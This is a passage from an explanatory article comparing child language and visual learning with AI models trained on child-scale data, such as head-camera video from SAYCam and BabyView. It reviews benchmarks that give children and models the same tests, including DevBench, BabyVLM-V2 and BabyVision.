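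A language model's success in learning grammatical constructions from a child's amount of language isn't evidence that children learn them the same way. A child might have an inborn preference that makes learning faster, even if a slower learner could manage without it. The models also had advantages over children. Their text was already divided into words, and much of it was edited writing for adults, which may contain more complex sentences than a three-year-old hears. They had access to every earlier word in a passage, which human memory can't provide, and the winning model went through the text hundreds of times. Wilcox and colleagues point out that a stricter experiment would also have to match the number of examples a child hears of the particular construction.

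### What a failure can prove

When a model trained on a child's amount of text fails, a better learner may still succeed with the same amount. In 2023, ELC-BERT scored 85% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, while the baseline OPT-125M scored 75% after training on the same text.

Training settings also affected Feng and Frank's results. With their standard settings, the simple counting model predicted children's speech better than the larger GPT-2 did until the training text reached between 800,000 and 1.6 million words. After they adjusted the settings, GPT-2 overtook it between 400,000 and 800,000 words. The standard settings were never the best in 20 comparisons. These networks could therefore have learned more from the same data with a different training procedure.

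A model may also fail because of what a transcript leaves out. A child who hears "put it back" can see what "it" is and where it belongs, while the model has only the three words. BabyLM entries with pictures have done worse than those without, even though pictures should supply some of the missing context. Charpentier and colleagues cite work suggesting that the ready-made image descriptions supplied by the organisers held these models back. Most of the pictures were also captioned photographs from the web, which don't show what a child sees while somebody is talking.

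## What does a model learn from video recorded by a child?

A camera on a child's head records roughly what the child sees while people are talking, which a transcript leaves out. Networks trained on this video learn visual features that help them recognise many kinds of object, and some learn to match a few dozen common nouns to pictures. They learn much less about words than networks trained on a similar number of captioned photographs.

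### SAYCam and BabyView

SAYCam contains about 500 hours of video from three children, Sam, Alice and Asa. Each child wore a camera for about two hours a week, starting at six to eight months old (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021, *SAYCam*). Recording continued until Sam was 30 months old, Alice was 31 months and Asa was 24 months. Sam has the most video, at 221 hours (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*). If he was awake for 12 hours a day, the camera captured about 2.5% of his waking time over the two years of recording.

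Three children can't represent children in general, and these three had unusually similar families. All three mothers were psychologists, the families spoke only English, and none of the children had a sibling during the recordings. Most of Asa's videos were recorded between 7 and 10 in the morning. Sam was diagnosed with autism at age three, after his recordings ended, though earlier research has found limited differences in how caregivers talk to autistic and non-autistic toddlers.

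BabyView, the source of the transcripts in the language experiments, covers more homes. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes a release with 868 hours of video from 31 families. The average of 28 hours per family is less than two and a half days of a child's waking life. The camera sits on the child's helmet and has a tall field of view, so it can capture an adult's face and the child's hands in the same picture. Parents decide when to record and can delete anything afterwards. In 24 of the 31 families, at least one parent has a graduate degree. According to BabyView's *Dataset*, a second release has 1,428 hours, and the project is aiming for 4,000, about the number of hours a child is awake in a year.

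A head camera moves with the child's head, not their eyes. Ramirez and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the camera's image. SAYCam's camera has a field of view of 109 by 70 degrees, so its images usually include what the child is looking at, along with many other things.

### Learning to see from one child's video

Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on each SAYCam child's video, without sound or labels. Their most successful method, DINO, uses two versions of a network, a student and a teacher. Each receives a differently cropped and recoloured copy of the same frame. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its output closer to the teacher's, and the teacher's parameters are a running average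 of the student's. Because the copies differ in their colours and edges, the student does best by responding to what they share, which is often the object or place in the frame.

The researchers tested the networks on nine tasks, including naming objects, recognising places and outlining things in a picture. They compared each score with that of a network trained by the same method on ImageNet's photographs, also without labels. The table gives the averages.

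| Training data | Average score relative to ImageNet training |
|---|---|
| All 1.28 million ImageNet challenge photographs | 100% |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5% |
| All three SAYCam children (472 hours) | 70.2% |
| Sam (194 hours) | 69.7% |
| A tenth of the ImageNet photographs | 69.7% |
| Alice (141 hours) | 66.5% |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras | 65.6% |
| Asa (137 hours) | 64.5% |
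| None (random parameters) | 18.6% |

Scores varied considerably between tasks, so the small differences in the middle of the table mean little. The more striking result is that Sam's video was about as useful as 128,000 photographs. At the five frames a second used in training, his 194 hours of video contain 3.5 million frames, 27 times the number of photographs. At one frame every five seconds, they contain about 140,000, close to the number of photographs. The network trained on all 3.5 million, so the comparison with 140,000 is fair only if the network learned very little from the extra, nearly identical frames.

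Networks trained on the children's video gave more weight to backgrounds than the ImageNet network did. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may need to see objects against many different backgrounds before it can separate the two, and a toddler's home has few. They also trained image generators on the same video and gave them the top halves of pictures to complete. The generators continued the colours, textures and rough outlines well, but one trained on Sam's video couldn't draw a dog's legs convincingly.

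The tests still used labels. For eight of the nine tasks, the researchers froze the trained network and added one layer that learned from labelled pictures to turn the network's output into answers. For ImageNet, that layer learned from all 1.28 million labelled photographs. The scores therefore measure how useful the features from a child's video are to a system that also has plenty of labels, not whether the network learned what a dog is from Sam's video.

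### How much video would be enough?

Estimates of how much video a network would need to match human performance depend heavily on the number of labels. In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) trained networks on up to 1,301 hours of video, including SAYCam, adults' head-camera recordings and films. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in video. Orhan extrapolated this trend to estimate how much video a network would need for the right answer to be among its first five guesses 90% of the time, a cautious estimate of human performance.

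The people whose performance set the human standard had practised with 13 labelled photographs per category, so Orhan first gave the networks the same number. The table shows how many years of continuous video the networks would need to reach that standard with 13 labels per category and with more. Orhan used two training methods. One was DINO, and the other cut the video into episodes of just under five minutes and trained the network to identify which episode a frame came from.

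| Labelled photographs | Episode method | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 900,000 years | 1.4 billion years |
| About 26,000 | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
| All of the training set, used to train only a final layer | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

Doubling the number of labels cut the estimates by a factor of more than a hundred. Orhan points out that people have seen many ImageNet objects and heard their names before they take the test, so 13 photographs per category understates how many labelled examples they have had. Nobody knows the true number, so the calculation can't give an estimate even to within a factor of a thousand.

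In 2023, Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, came to a much more optimistic conclusion. The earlier study had kept the networks and pictures small while increasing the amount of video. This time Orhan varied all three, with up to 4,971 hours of video, and fitted the results to a formula:

accuracy = (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> log *n*) × (*a*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> log *d*) × (*a*<sub>3</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub> log *r*)

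Here *n* is the amount of video, *d* is the number of parameters, *r* is the number of pixels in each picture, and the *a* and *b* terms are constants. Because the formula multiplies the three parts, a larger network with sharper pictures gains more from each extra hour of video.

| Video | Parameters | Picture size (pixels) | Accuracy with 13,000 labels | Accuracy with about 26,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
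| 5,000 hours (measured) | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| 10,000 hours (projected) | 1.3 billion | 672 × 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| 20,000 hours (projected) | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

A five-year-old has been awake for about 20,000 hours, so by this projection a network could match people on ImageNet with a child's amount of video. It passes 90% only with the larger number of labels, however. About three-quarters of the video also came from adults, many of them cooking, repairing things or doing other tasks that a toddler doesn't do. (Orhan argues that this matters little, because in earlier work with Lake, equal lengths of children's and adults' video gave similar results.)

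Orhan projects that a network would need much more video, about 124,000 hours, to match people on a set of photographs distorted by noise, recolouring and other changes. That's six times as long as a five-year-old has been awake. Huber and colleagues found that children of about that age already cope with distortion almost as well as adults.

Using a newer version of DINO and a network of fixed size, Long and colleagues estimate that the network would need more than 10 million hours of video recorded by children to match people on ImageNet, or about 2,300 years at 12 waking hours a day. When they trained it on SAYCam and the first half of the BabyView recordings, it scored 53.3% on one ImageNet test, and adding the second half didn't change the score. The same network trained on ImageNet's own photographs scored 77.6%.

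These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Orhan's 2023 study also produced estimates in the millions of years when it increased only the amount of video and kept the network and pictures small. The disagreement is mostly about whether larger networks and sharper pictures would keep helping at the projected rate. Researchers could test this by training the network in the last row of the table. Orhan's projection extends only four times beyond the measured data on each count, whereas the estimate of 10 million hours extends thousands of times beyond the available video.

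Models have learned more easily from the speech in these recordings than from the video. Long and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 1.7 million words of BabyView transcripts, and it got 63.5% of the sentence pairs right on the grammar test Zorro. When trained on the same number of words from carefully hand-transcribed conversations, it got 63.7%. They suspect the speech is easier to learn from because a transcript of speech at home looks much like the text that language models usually train on, while a frame from a toddler's head camera looks very different from a composed photograph. Transcription also divides the speech into words before the model receives it, but the video isn't divided up in a similar way.

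### Matching Sam's words to what he saw

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined 61 hours of Sam's video, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months, with transcripts of what people said to him. The transcripts contain about 225,000 running words in 37,500 utterances. The video covers about 1% of Sam's waking time over that period, and the researchers estimate that the transcripts contain 0.8% to 2.2% of the language he heard.

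Their model, CVCL, has one network for pictures and one for words. The picture network was first trained on Sam's video without labels, and most of its parameters then stayed fixed. It turns a frame into a list of 512 numbers. The word network has a list of the same length for each word, which starts out random. It turns an utterance into a single list by averaging the lists of its words. The model measures how similar a frame is to an utterance by comparing their lists.

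Training is contrastive, which means that the model learns by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. In each step it receives eight utterances, each with a frame recorded at about the same time. It calculates the similarity of every frame to every utterance, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the similarity of the eight true pairs and lower that of the others. For the frames, the error to reduce is:

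error = −(1/*N*) × Σ log [exp(*s*<sub>ii</sub>/τ) ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>/τ)]

*N* is the number of pairs and *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between frame *i* and utterance *j*. The fraction in brackets is the probability the model gives to the right utterance, and τ, set at 0.07, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect it. If the right utterance has a similarity of 0.4 and the other seven have 0.1, its probability is 91%. A second error does the same for choosing a frame for each utterance, and the model uses the average of the two errors.

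The model can't learn what "ball" means from a single pair of frame and utterance. An adult may say "throw the ball" while the frame shows a lawn, a dog and the ball, or no ball at all. But across many utterances, frames with balls go with the word "ball" more often than they would by chance, so the adjustments linking the two add up, while those from accidental pairings tend to cancel out. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

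To test CVCL, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from Sam's recordings, only one of which showed the thing named. They ran 100 trials for each of 22 words, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% |
| CVCL with utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% |
| CVCL with an untrained picture network | 38.0% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web | 66.7% |
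| Simple classifier trained on thousands of labelled frames | 81.6% |
| The same classifier with 1% of the labels | 65.9% |

The result with mismatched frames shows that CVCL could not do well without linking words to pictures. If CVCL guessed only when it could not identify the answer, it identified about 49% of the answers. This estimate uses the same correction as the one for children who learned "koba".

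CVCL came within five percentage points of CLIP, or beat it, on 11 of the 22 words. It did worse on things that look different from one frame to the next, such as toys, than on things that always look similar, such as Sam's crib. "Hand" was especially difficult because people mostly said the word while Sam was playing in the sand, so the model associated it with sand. A child could make the same mistake, but has other evidence to correct it, such as somebody holding the hand they're talking about.

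The classifier did slightly better than CVCL when it was trained on 1% of the labelled frames. Vong and colleagues used the number of examples each model had received to make a rough estimate that one labelled frame is as useful as at least seven utterances containing the word. They also conclude that a model can learn many early words from ten to a hundred natural pairs of word and picture.

Those counts leave out repetition. CVCL's training settings allowed up to 400 passes through its data, which would come to 90 million running words. That is more than Frank's upper bound for the number of words a five-year-old has heard, although it would be the same 225,000 running words repeated.

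Scores fell sharply on pictures that didn't come from Sam's life. In a second test with 64 words, the pictures showed single objects on a white background, much like those psychologists show to infants. CVCL got 34.7% right, compared with 99.4% for CLIP. CVCL scored above 50% on 16 of the words and no better than guessing on six. Corrected for guessing, its overall score was about 13%. Some of the words were very rare in training, such as "kayak" and "pizza", which had three examples each, compared with 481 for "ball".

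Brenden Lake, the senior author, told Scientific American that "today's models don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise in meaningful ways. The study supports this for a small set of common nouns in a familiar home. Training on 400 million image-text pairs made CLIP far better at recognising the same kinds of thing elsewhere.

### Three children, and the choice of test pictures

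The study of Sam left open whether the method would work for another child, or for videos the model hadn't been trained on. In the first experiment, the test frames came from the same videos as the training frames, so having seen the same ball on the same afternoon could have helped the model. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used speech-recognition software to transcribe all the SAYCam videos, which gave them about seven times as many utterances.

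Training on automatic transcripts of the original videos lowered the score on the 22 words from 61.6% to 56.9%. A model trained only on Sam's other videos scored 57.1%, so the result didn't depend on seeing the same scenes. Training on all of Sam's videos, more than three times the original amount, raised the score to only 63.2%. More video from the same rooms may add little, or the test may leave little room for higher scores, since even CLIP got only 66.7%.

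They then trained separate models for each child and tested them on 41 words, using frames from that child's own videos. The best models scored 51% for Sam, 49% for Asa and 43% for Alice, all well above the 25% expected from guessing. After watching some of Alice's videos, the researchers suspected that the score for her model was lower because her parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. In the version published under the same title, Vong and Lake (2026) also report some success when a model trained on one child's video was tested on things in another child's home.

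The choice of test frames made all these scores higher than they would be on random frames. For the 41-word test, Vong and Lake started with 156 concrete words. They used CLIP to find video frames that seemed to show each thing, and a person then removed the wrong ones. They kept only words with at least ten good frames from every child, which favours things that children often see clearly, such as cups and shoes.

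Testing the model with clear pictures of common things is defensible, because psychologists test infants with such pictures too and the model still had to learn from unselected video. But the scores don't measure the share of a toddler's vocabulary that the model learned. In the replication, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, also helped select the utterances that the researchers used to decide when to stop training. It therefore had a small influence on the models, even though they learned only from the children's recordings.

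### Children's video against captioned photographs

In May 2026, Lin, Rust and colleagues at Meta and several universities tested a wider range of language in *EgoBabyVLM* and got much worse results. They trained networks on 863 hours of BabyView and on three other collections, which they cut to roughly similar numbers of frames and utterances. The three were instructional videos from the web, a set of captioned photographs, and Ego4D, which adults recorded with head cameras.

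The Machine-DevBench test takes its words from the training text of the model being tested. A fixed test can penalise a model for words it never encountered, which is likely when the training set is small. Machine-DevBench also groups words by how often they occurred in training, with each group covering frequencies several times higher than the last, so researchers can measure how much repetition helps. Its questions, about 3,700 in total, test nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction, and guessing would get half of them right.

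The researchers also measured how closely speech and pictures match in each collection. They used CLIP to score the similarity of every utterance to the frame recorded with it, and then shuffled the utterances and scored the new pairs:

alignment = JSD(scores of true pairs, scores of shuffled pairs)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two distributions are. It ranges from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they have no overlap. A JSD of 0 here would mean that the speech fits the pictures no better than random speech would.

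The table shows detailed results for a contrastive network like CVCL and the overall score for a second kind of network, which learns to write the words that go with a picture.

| Training data | Alignment | Contrastive: words | Contrastive: grammar | Contrastive: overall | Writing network: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.4% | 53.8% | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Ego4D | 0.017 | 50.2% | 51.5% | 50.8% | 49.3% |
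| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 60.6% | 51.6% | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 68.8% | 64.1% | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The networks learned almost nothing from BabyView that the tests could detect. They learned much more from captioned photographs, but large models trained on web-scale data scored higher still, from 79% to 93% overall.

Photographs and home video differ in many ways besides alignment, so Lin and colleagues isolated its effect by keeping the photographs and mismatching some of the captions. The contrastive network's overall score fell from 66.5% to 65.9% when they shuffled a quarter of the captions, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three-quarters and 48.8% with all of them. Nothing else changed, so this is strong evidence that alignment matters. The contrastive method can also tolerate a lot of mismatch, since with three-quarters of the captions shuffled it still did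 much better than it did with BabyView.

BabyView's speech matches the scene even less often than that. Tan and colleagues found a close match for about 13% of utterances in recordings from the same project. Linear interpolation between the last two shuffled scores gives a score of about 55% for 13% correct captions, close to BabyView's 53.6%. The calculation is rough because the two studies define a match differently, but it suggests that the rarity of matches could account for most of the failure.

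The tests used with Sam's video and with BabyView differ greatly in difficulty, which may be why their results seem to conflict. The model trained on Sam's video did best with frequent nouns and frames from his own home. On pictures of isolated objects, it scored about 13% after correcting for guessing, compared with about 7% for the BabyView network on words after the same correction. BabyView's recordings also come from many homes, so a network trained on them gets fewer examples of any one family's cup or ball.

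Learning from speech and video together did not make the networks better at either one separately. After the BabyView networks learned to link the two, their scores on text-only tests fell from 72.4% to 71.4% for one kind of language network and from 58.8% to 54.6% for the other. This counts somewhat against the theory that hearing the names of things helps children see them better, but these training methods may just be a poor imitation of how children combine what they hear and see.

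Lin and colleagues have turned the test into a public challenge. Entrants may train only on BabyView's first release, and they can't start from a network already trained on other data. Meta's *Leaderboard* lists web-trained models for reference, not as entries. The organisers suggest several directions, including methods that connect speech to things that appeared a few seconds earlier or later, or that use pointing and gaze to work out what somebody is talking about.

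### What a recording leaves out

All these models had far less experience than a child. All of SAYCam amounts to only about 40 days of waking life, and it contains no touch, taste or smell. When a network trained on it fails, more video or another sense might have helped. Orhan and Lake expect their networks would improve with a hundred times as much video, which would be closer to a child's real experience, but they say nobody knows how much the networks would improve.

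The effect of the models' inability to act is harder to assess, because they may have benefited from the child's actions. A network trained on recordings can't turn a cup over to find out what is underneath, as a child can, but its training data include the results of the child's choices. Sam picked up the cup, brought it close to his face and turned it in the light, so the video contains the views he chose. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their model's success depends partly on Sam's actions and attention. The model might have learned much less from video shot by a camera on a table in the same room.

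CVCL also learned from separate still frames, which makes a word like "jump" hard to learn, and from transcripts, which leave out the emphasis adults put on a new word.

Researchers can't control everything a child sees, but they can control what a newly hatched chick sees. At Indiana University, Justin Wood raised chicks in boxes where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, and found that they could later recognise it from new angles. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood simulated the view of a chick moving around such a box and trained networks on the resulting images. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles. The chicks and the networks had nearly the same visual input, which no study of children has achieved, but they only had to tell one simple object from another.

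## Can children and models be given the same test?

ELC-BERT, the 2023 BabyLM winner, got 80% of the grammar pairs right after training on 10 million words. We can't tell from this score whether the model learned as efficiently as a child, because three-year-olds can't take the test. They can't read the sentences, and many would lose interest long before the end. Comparing how much data a child and a model received is informative only if both have reached the same level.

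Researchers usually test young children by saying a word and watching which picture they look at or point to, or by asking parents to fill in a checklist. They usually test models on benchmarks designed for adults, or by measuring how much probability a model gives to the right word. These methods can give different results for the same word. A language model may give "dog" a high probability after "the barking" but have no way of picking out a dog in a photograph, which a toddler may be able to do even if they can't finish the sentence.

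### Comparing choices

*DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) takes seven tasks that researchers had already given to people and adapts them for networks that match pictures with words.

| Task | What people do | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Looking while listening | Hear a word and look at one of two pictures | 294 children aged 18 to 30 months |
| Picture vocabulary | Choose one of four pictures for a word such as "swordfish" | 1,780 people, aged 3 to 12 or adult |
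| Grammar | Choose one of four pictures for a sentence such as "The brown horse chases the white dog" | 514 children aged 11 and 12 |
| Word order | Judge whether a sentence fits a picture | 171 adults |
| Word association | Say the first word that comes to mind | More than 7,000 children and adults |
| Infant categories | Look at pairs of pictures | 73 infants aged 4, 10 or 14 months |
| Object similarity | Pick the odd one out of three | 12,340 adults |

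DevBench measures whether a model's choices are distributed like people's. Machine-DevBench, a later test for networks trained on BabyView, counts correct answers instead. If a quarter of three-year-olds choose the shark when they hear "swordfish", a model that never confuses the two is more accurate than the children but less like them.

For the tasks that involve choosing a picture, the first step is to turn the model's scores into probabilities:

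*p*<sub>i</sub> = *e*<sup>βm<sub>i</sub></sup> ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> *e*<sup>βm<sub>j</sub></sup>

Here *m*<sub>i</sub> is how well the model thinks picture *i* matches the word, and β controls how strongly it favours the best match. The second step compares these probabilities with *h*<sub>i</sub>, the share of people who chose each picture:

*D* = Σ *h*<sub>i</sub> log(*h*<sub>i</sub>/*p*<sub>i</sub>)

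*D* is 0 if the model and the people make exactly the same choices, and it rises as they diverge. The researchers average *D* over all the questions and use whichever value of β makes the average lowest, so a model's overall confidence doesn't affect the result.

On picture vocabulary, *D* was 0.09 between two random halves of the human participants, 0.18 for the best model and 0.74 for an untrained network. CVCL, the model trained on Sam's head-camera video, also scored 0.74. On grammar, *D* was 0.03 between people and 0.58 for the best model. The grammar test uses cartoons, which may put models trained mostly on photographs at a disadvantage.

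A high score on the infant categories task doesn't show that a network has learned anything. An untrained network's correlation with the infants was 0.25, the same as the correlation between two groups of infants. CVCL came closer to the infants than any other trained model, with a correlation of 0.14. Tan and colleagues suggest that it represents pictures more as infants do, but the untrained network's higher score makes the evidence for this weak.

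DevBench's most useful result comes from its picture vocabulary test, which has data for the widest range of ages. Less accurate models made choices more like those of younger children, and more accurate models made choices more like those of older children and adults. The same comparison isn't possible yet for early grammar, because the youngest children who took the grammar test were 11.

### Tests designed for babies

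In February 2025, the US National Institutes of Health released the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of standard tests for children up to 42 months old. In one test, a child sees pairs of animals and has to "feed" the one that hasn't appeared before. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted all the toolbox's visual tests into ten tasks for models. It replaced most of the cartoons with images from SAYCam, a set of head-camera recordings from three children, so that a model trained on those recordings would be tested on familiar kinds of pictures.

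They also trained a small model, BabyLLaVA-V2, from random parameters on SAYCam video and speech, then trained it further on about 150,000 examples of the tasks. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Guessing | BabyLLaVA-V2 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up to 12 objects | 8 | 45 | 39 | 69 | 99 |
| Which picture has more? (repeated objects) | 50 | 98 | 88 | 89 | 98 |
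| Which picture has more? (whole video frames) | 50 | 53 | 79 | 87 | 96 |
| Finding an identical object | 33 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 100 |
| Remembering which animal is new | 25 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Picture vocabulary | 25 | 27 | 94 | 95 | 92 |

The small model BabyLLaVA-V2 beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, at counting and at one version of comparing quantities. GPT-4o could hardly count beyond five, but unlike BabyLLaVA-V2, it had not been trained on these tasks. When Wang and colleagues tested BabyLLaVA-V2 on two tasks left out of its training, it did little better than guessing, even though one was very similar to counting and the other to picture vocabulary.

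Practice didn't help on every task. BabyLLaVA-V2 had almost 64,000 practice examples for picture vocabulary and still scored only two points above guessing. The original test is for children aged 25 months and older, and the average two-year-old says about 300 words.

These scores can't yet be converted into ages, because the toolbox's typical results for each age come from children who saw the original cartoons, not frames from SAYCam. In 2025 the researchers were starting to give the adapted tasks to children online, and expected this to take a couple of years. Until then, the human scores come only from adults.

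### Silhouettes, blurred pictures and rearranged animals

Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes an object recognition test that gives toddlers and models the same pictures. The child hears the name of one of eight familiar kinds of object and picks it out from a small group. The pictures come in five versions: ordinary photographs, silhouettes, blurred photographs, figures made of a few simple solid shapes, and small patches of detail. Children recognised the silhouettes about as well as the photographs and did worse on the other three versions, so toddlers seem to need little more than an outline to recognise an object.

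Testing with different versions of a picture can reveal differences between children and models that a single accuracy score would not. A network could match toddlers on photographs by relying on fur or paint, then fail on the silhouettes. The distorted photographs that Huber and colleagues gave to older children reveal differences in the same way. According to Indiana University, larger models generally do better on the toddler test, but their performance depends heavily on the version of the picture.

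*Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers?* compares a wide range of trained networks with results from earlier experiments on toddlers. Many networks matched simple-shape models of objects to photographs of the same kind of object about as well as two-year-olds are estimated to recognise such models. The strongest networks also came close to three-year-olds in preferring shape to texture.

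The networks did much worse on tests of how an object's parts are arranged. One test flips the top half of an animal's silhouette, so that the head is above the back legs, and rejoins the outline. Adults find the result much harder to recognise, but the change made little difference to most networks. Children begin to use the arrangement of parts at around 20 months, though the ability takes years to mature. Toddlers' scores on these silhouettes are unknown. Networks trained on head-camera video did not match toddlers in either their preference for shape or their sensitivity to arrangement.

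The toddlers and the networks also did different tasks. Toddlers responded to a spoken request, while the study measured how similar each network's internal representations of two pictures were. This method works for networks that know no words, but their scores are only roughly comparable to the toddlers'.

### Do models learn in the same order as children?

Even if a model and a child can't take the same test, researchers can compare the order in which they learn things. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* tracked 611 words from the American toddler checklist while four language models trained on books and Wikipedia. It counted a word as learned by children at the age when half of them say it, and by a model when the word's surprisal had fallen halfway from the random-guessing level to the lowest level the model reached. For example, if random guessing gave 15 bits and the model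 eventually got down to 5, it had learned the word when it reached 10 bits.

Children and the models learned words in very different orders. A word's frequency explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned it, but only about 1% in children. Children hear words like "the" constantly but start saying them late, which hides some of the effect of frequency. Children tended to learn short words and words for concrete things first, while the models learned longer words earlier and concreteness made no difference. Both children and most of the models were slower to learn words that usually appear in long sentences.

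Some of these differences may exist because the models read books while the children heard speech. But the result for concreteness suggests that patterns in text don't explain why children learn "ball" before "idea", and being able to see and touch a ball probably helps. *Predicting Word Learning in Children from the Performance of Computer Vision Systems* (2022) supports this explanation. It found that the age at which children learn different categories of words is related to how well image-recognition and captioning systems handle them, even after accounting for word frequency. The systems also did better with words that people rate as concrete. Words that are easy to link to pictures may be easier for both children and models to learn.

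Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts in Humans*, asked whether a computer vision model and people learn mathematical concepts in the same order. They trained a network to name ImageNet photographs and tested it after each of its 90 passes through them. The test had 43 questions, each with six drawings, five of which shared a geometric property such as being a circle. They took the network's answer to be the drawing whose representation was least like the others. They then compared the network's progress with results from 400 people aged 6 to 51.

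People improved with experience on all seven groups of concepts. The network improved on only four, including topology and simple figures, and made almost no progress with symmetry, mirror images, or transformations such as rotation. People did much better overall, and the correlation between their scores and the network's was 0.50. The network also came to represent quantities somewhat as people do, with nearby numbers harder to tell apart than distant ones, although nobody had trained it to count.

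To compare the model with people, Wang and Varma treated two passes through the photographs as one year of a person's life, so that 90 passes would cover a 45-year range of ages. That scale isn't based on how much people see. A correlation between two curves that both rise and then level off is also weak evidence of a shared process, because many kinds of learner produce such curves with practice.

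A closer match would show that a learner can produce the same order without a child's body or inborn knowledge, which would count against explanations of the order that depend on either one. It would not show that the model learns in the same way as children, because some things may be harder for any learner.

A model can also develop in the same order as children while learning from far more data. In DevBench, the picture vocabulary choices of a network called OpenCLIP were most like younger children's early in training and most like older people's later on. By the end of training, it had processed 32 billion pictures, about 126 times as many as a five-year-old has seen if each fixation counts as one picture.

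### Is an AI as smart as a four-year-old?

In 2015, Stellan Ohlsson and colleagues gave the verbal part of an IQ test for young children to ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as what a knife is for. They wrote short programs to turn questions like "Why do we shake hands?" into searches of the database. ConceptNet's score was average for a four-year-old and below average for children aged five to seven. It did best on vocabulary and on explaining how two things are alike, and badly on questions that required common sense. Because the results were uneven, Ohlsson and colleagues said the score did not mean ConceptNet had a four-year-old's verbal abilities.

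A mental age is the age at which the average child gets the same score. A child's mental age can indicate abilities the test didn't measure, because many abilities develop together. A child with a typical four-year-old's vocabulary can probably also follow a simple story and count a few toys. ConceptNet could do neither, so its score didn't indicate abilities beyond those tested.

Language models make the problem worse, because even a small change to a test can move their scores from one age group's level to another's. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave letter puzzles to 42 Dutch schoolchildren aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. For example, if "a b" changes to "a c", then "g h" should change to "g i". They then set the same puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in an invented alphabet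 of keyboard symbols, showing the order of the alphabet each time. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, and the last row averages the four models' scores.

| | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |
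| Average of the models | 73 | 60 | 34 |

On puzzles with the same rules, GPT-4o did nearly as well as adults when the puzzles used Latin letters, but worse than eight-year-olds when they used symbols. The University of Amsterdam's announcement that children had "easily defeated AI" used the symbol scores, which were 67% for children and 34% for the models. With Latin letters, the models scored 73% and the children 62%.

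The drop shows that these models relied on a familiar alphabet in a way that children did not. But the size of the gap depends partly on how the test was run and scored. Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, so the models couldn't work through a puzzle in writing, while the children could think for as long as they liked. They also marked answers wrong for following a different but defensible rule, such as always changing the last letter to "c". Between 5% and 21% of each model's answers were of this kind. They also cite work in which GPT-4 solved similar puzzles by writing and running a program that gave each symbol a number.

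All four models date from 2024. Models released since then normally write out their reasoning before they answer, so these scores are a poor guide to how newer models would do.

### Preschool puzzles in 2026

Models have improved quickly on a harder set of visual puzzles. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions that need little language or knowledge, such as following a line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow or counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults averaged 94%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

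Twenty children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school, took a 20-question version of the test, short enough for one lesson. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds.

Chen and colleagues think models fail because they turn the picture into a description and lose details that are hard to put into words. When two lines cross, for example, a model may continue along the wrong one. No model got more than 21% of the block-counting questions right, while the adults got them all right.

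In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published much higher results. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% on BabyVision, and 85.6% when it could also write and run code. Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size, scored 28.9% on BabyVision. An age estimate based on the January results would have been out of date within eight months.

The same results also show why a single age would be misleading, since it would average adult-level skills with toddler-level ones. Claude Opus 4.6 got 91.3% on a test of advanced science questions and 12.6% on BabyVision. That combination would be almost impossible for a person, because anyone who can answer graduate-level science questions learned to follow a line with their eyes many years earlier. Models don't have to learn skills in that order. A model can solve problems in research mathematics after training on huge amounts of mathematical text, even though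 its training may have included very little that requires tracing a path through a maze.

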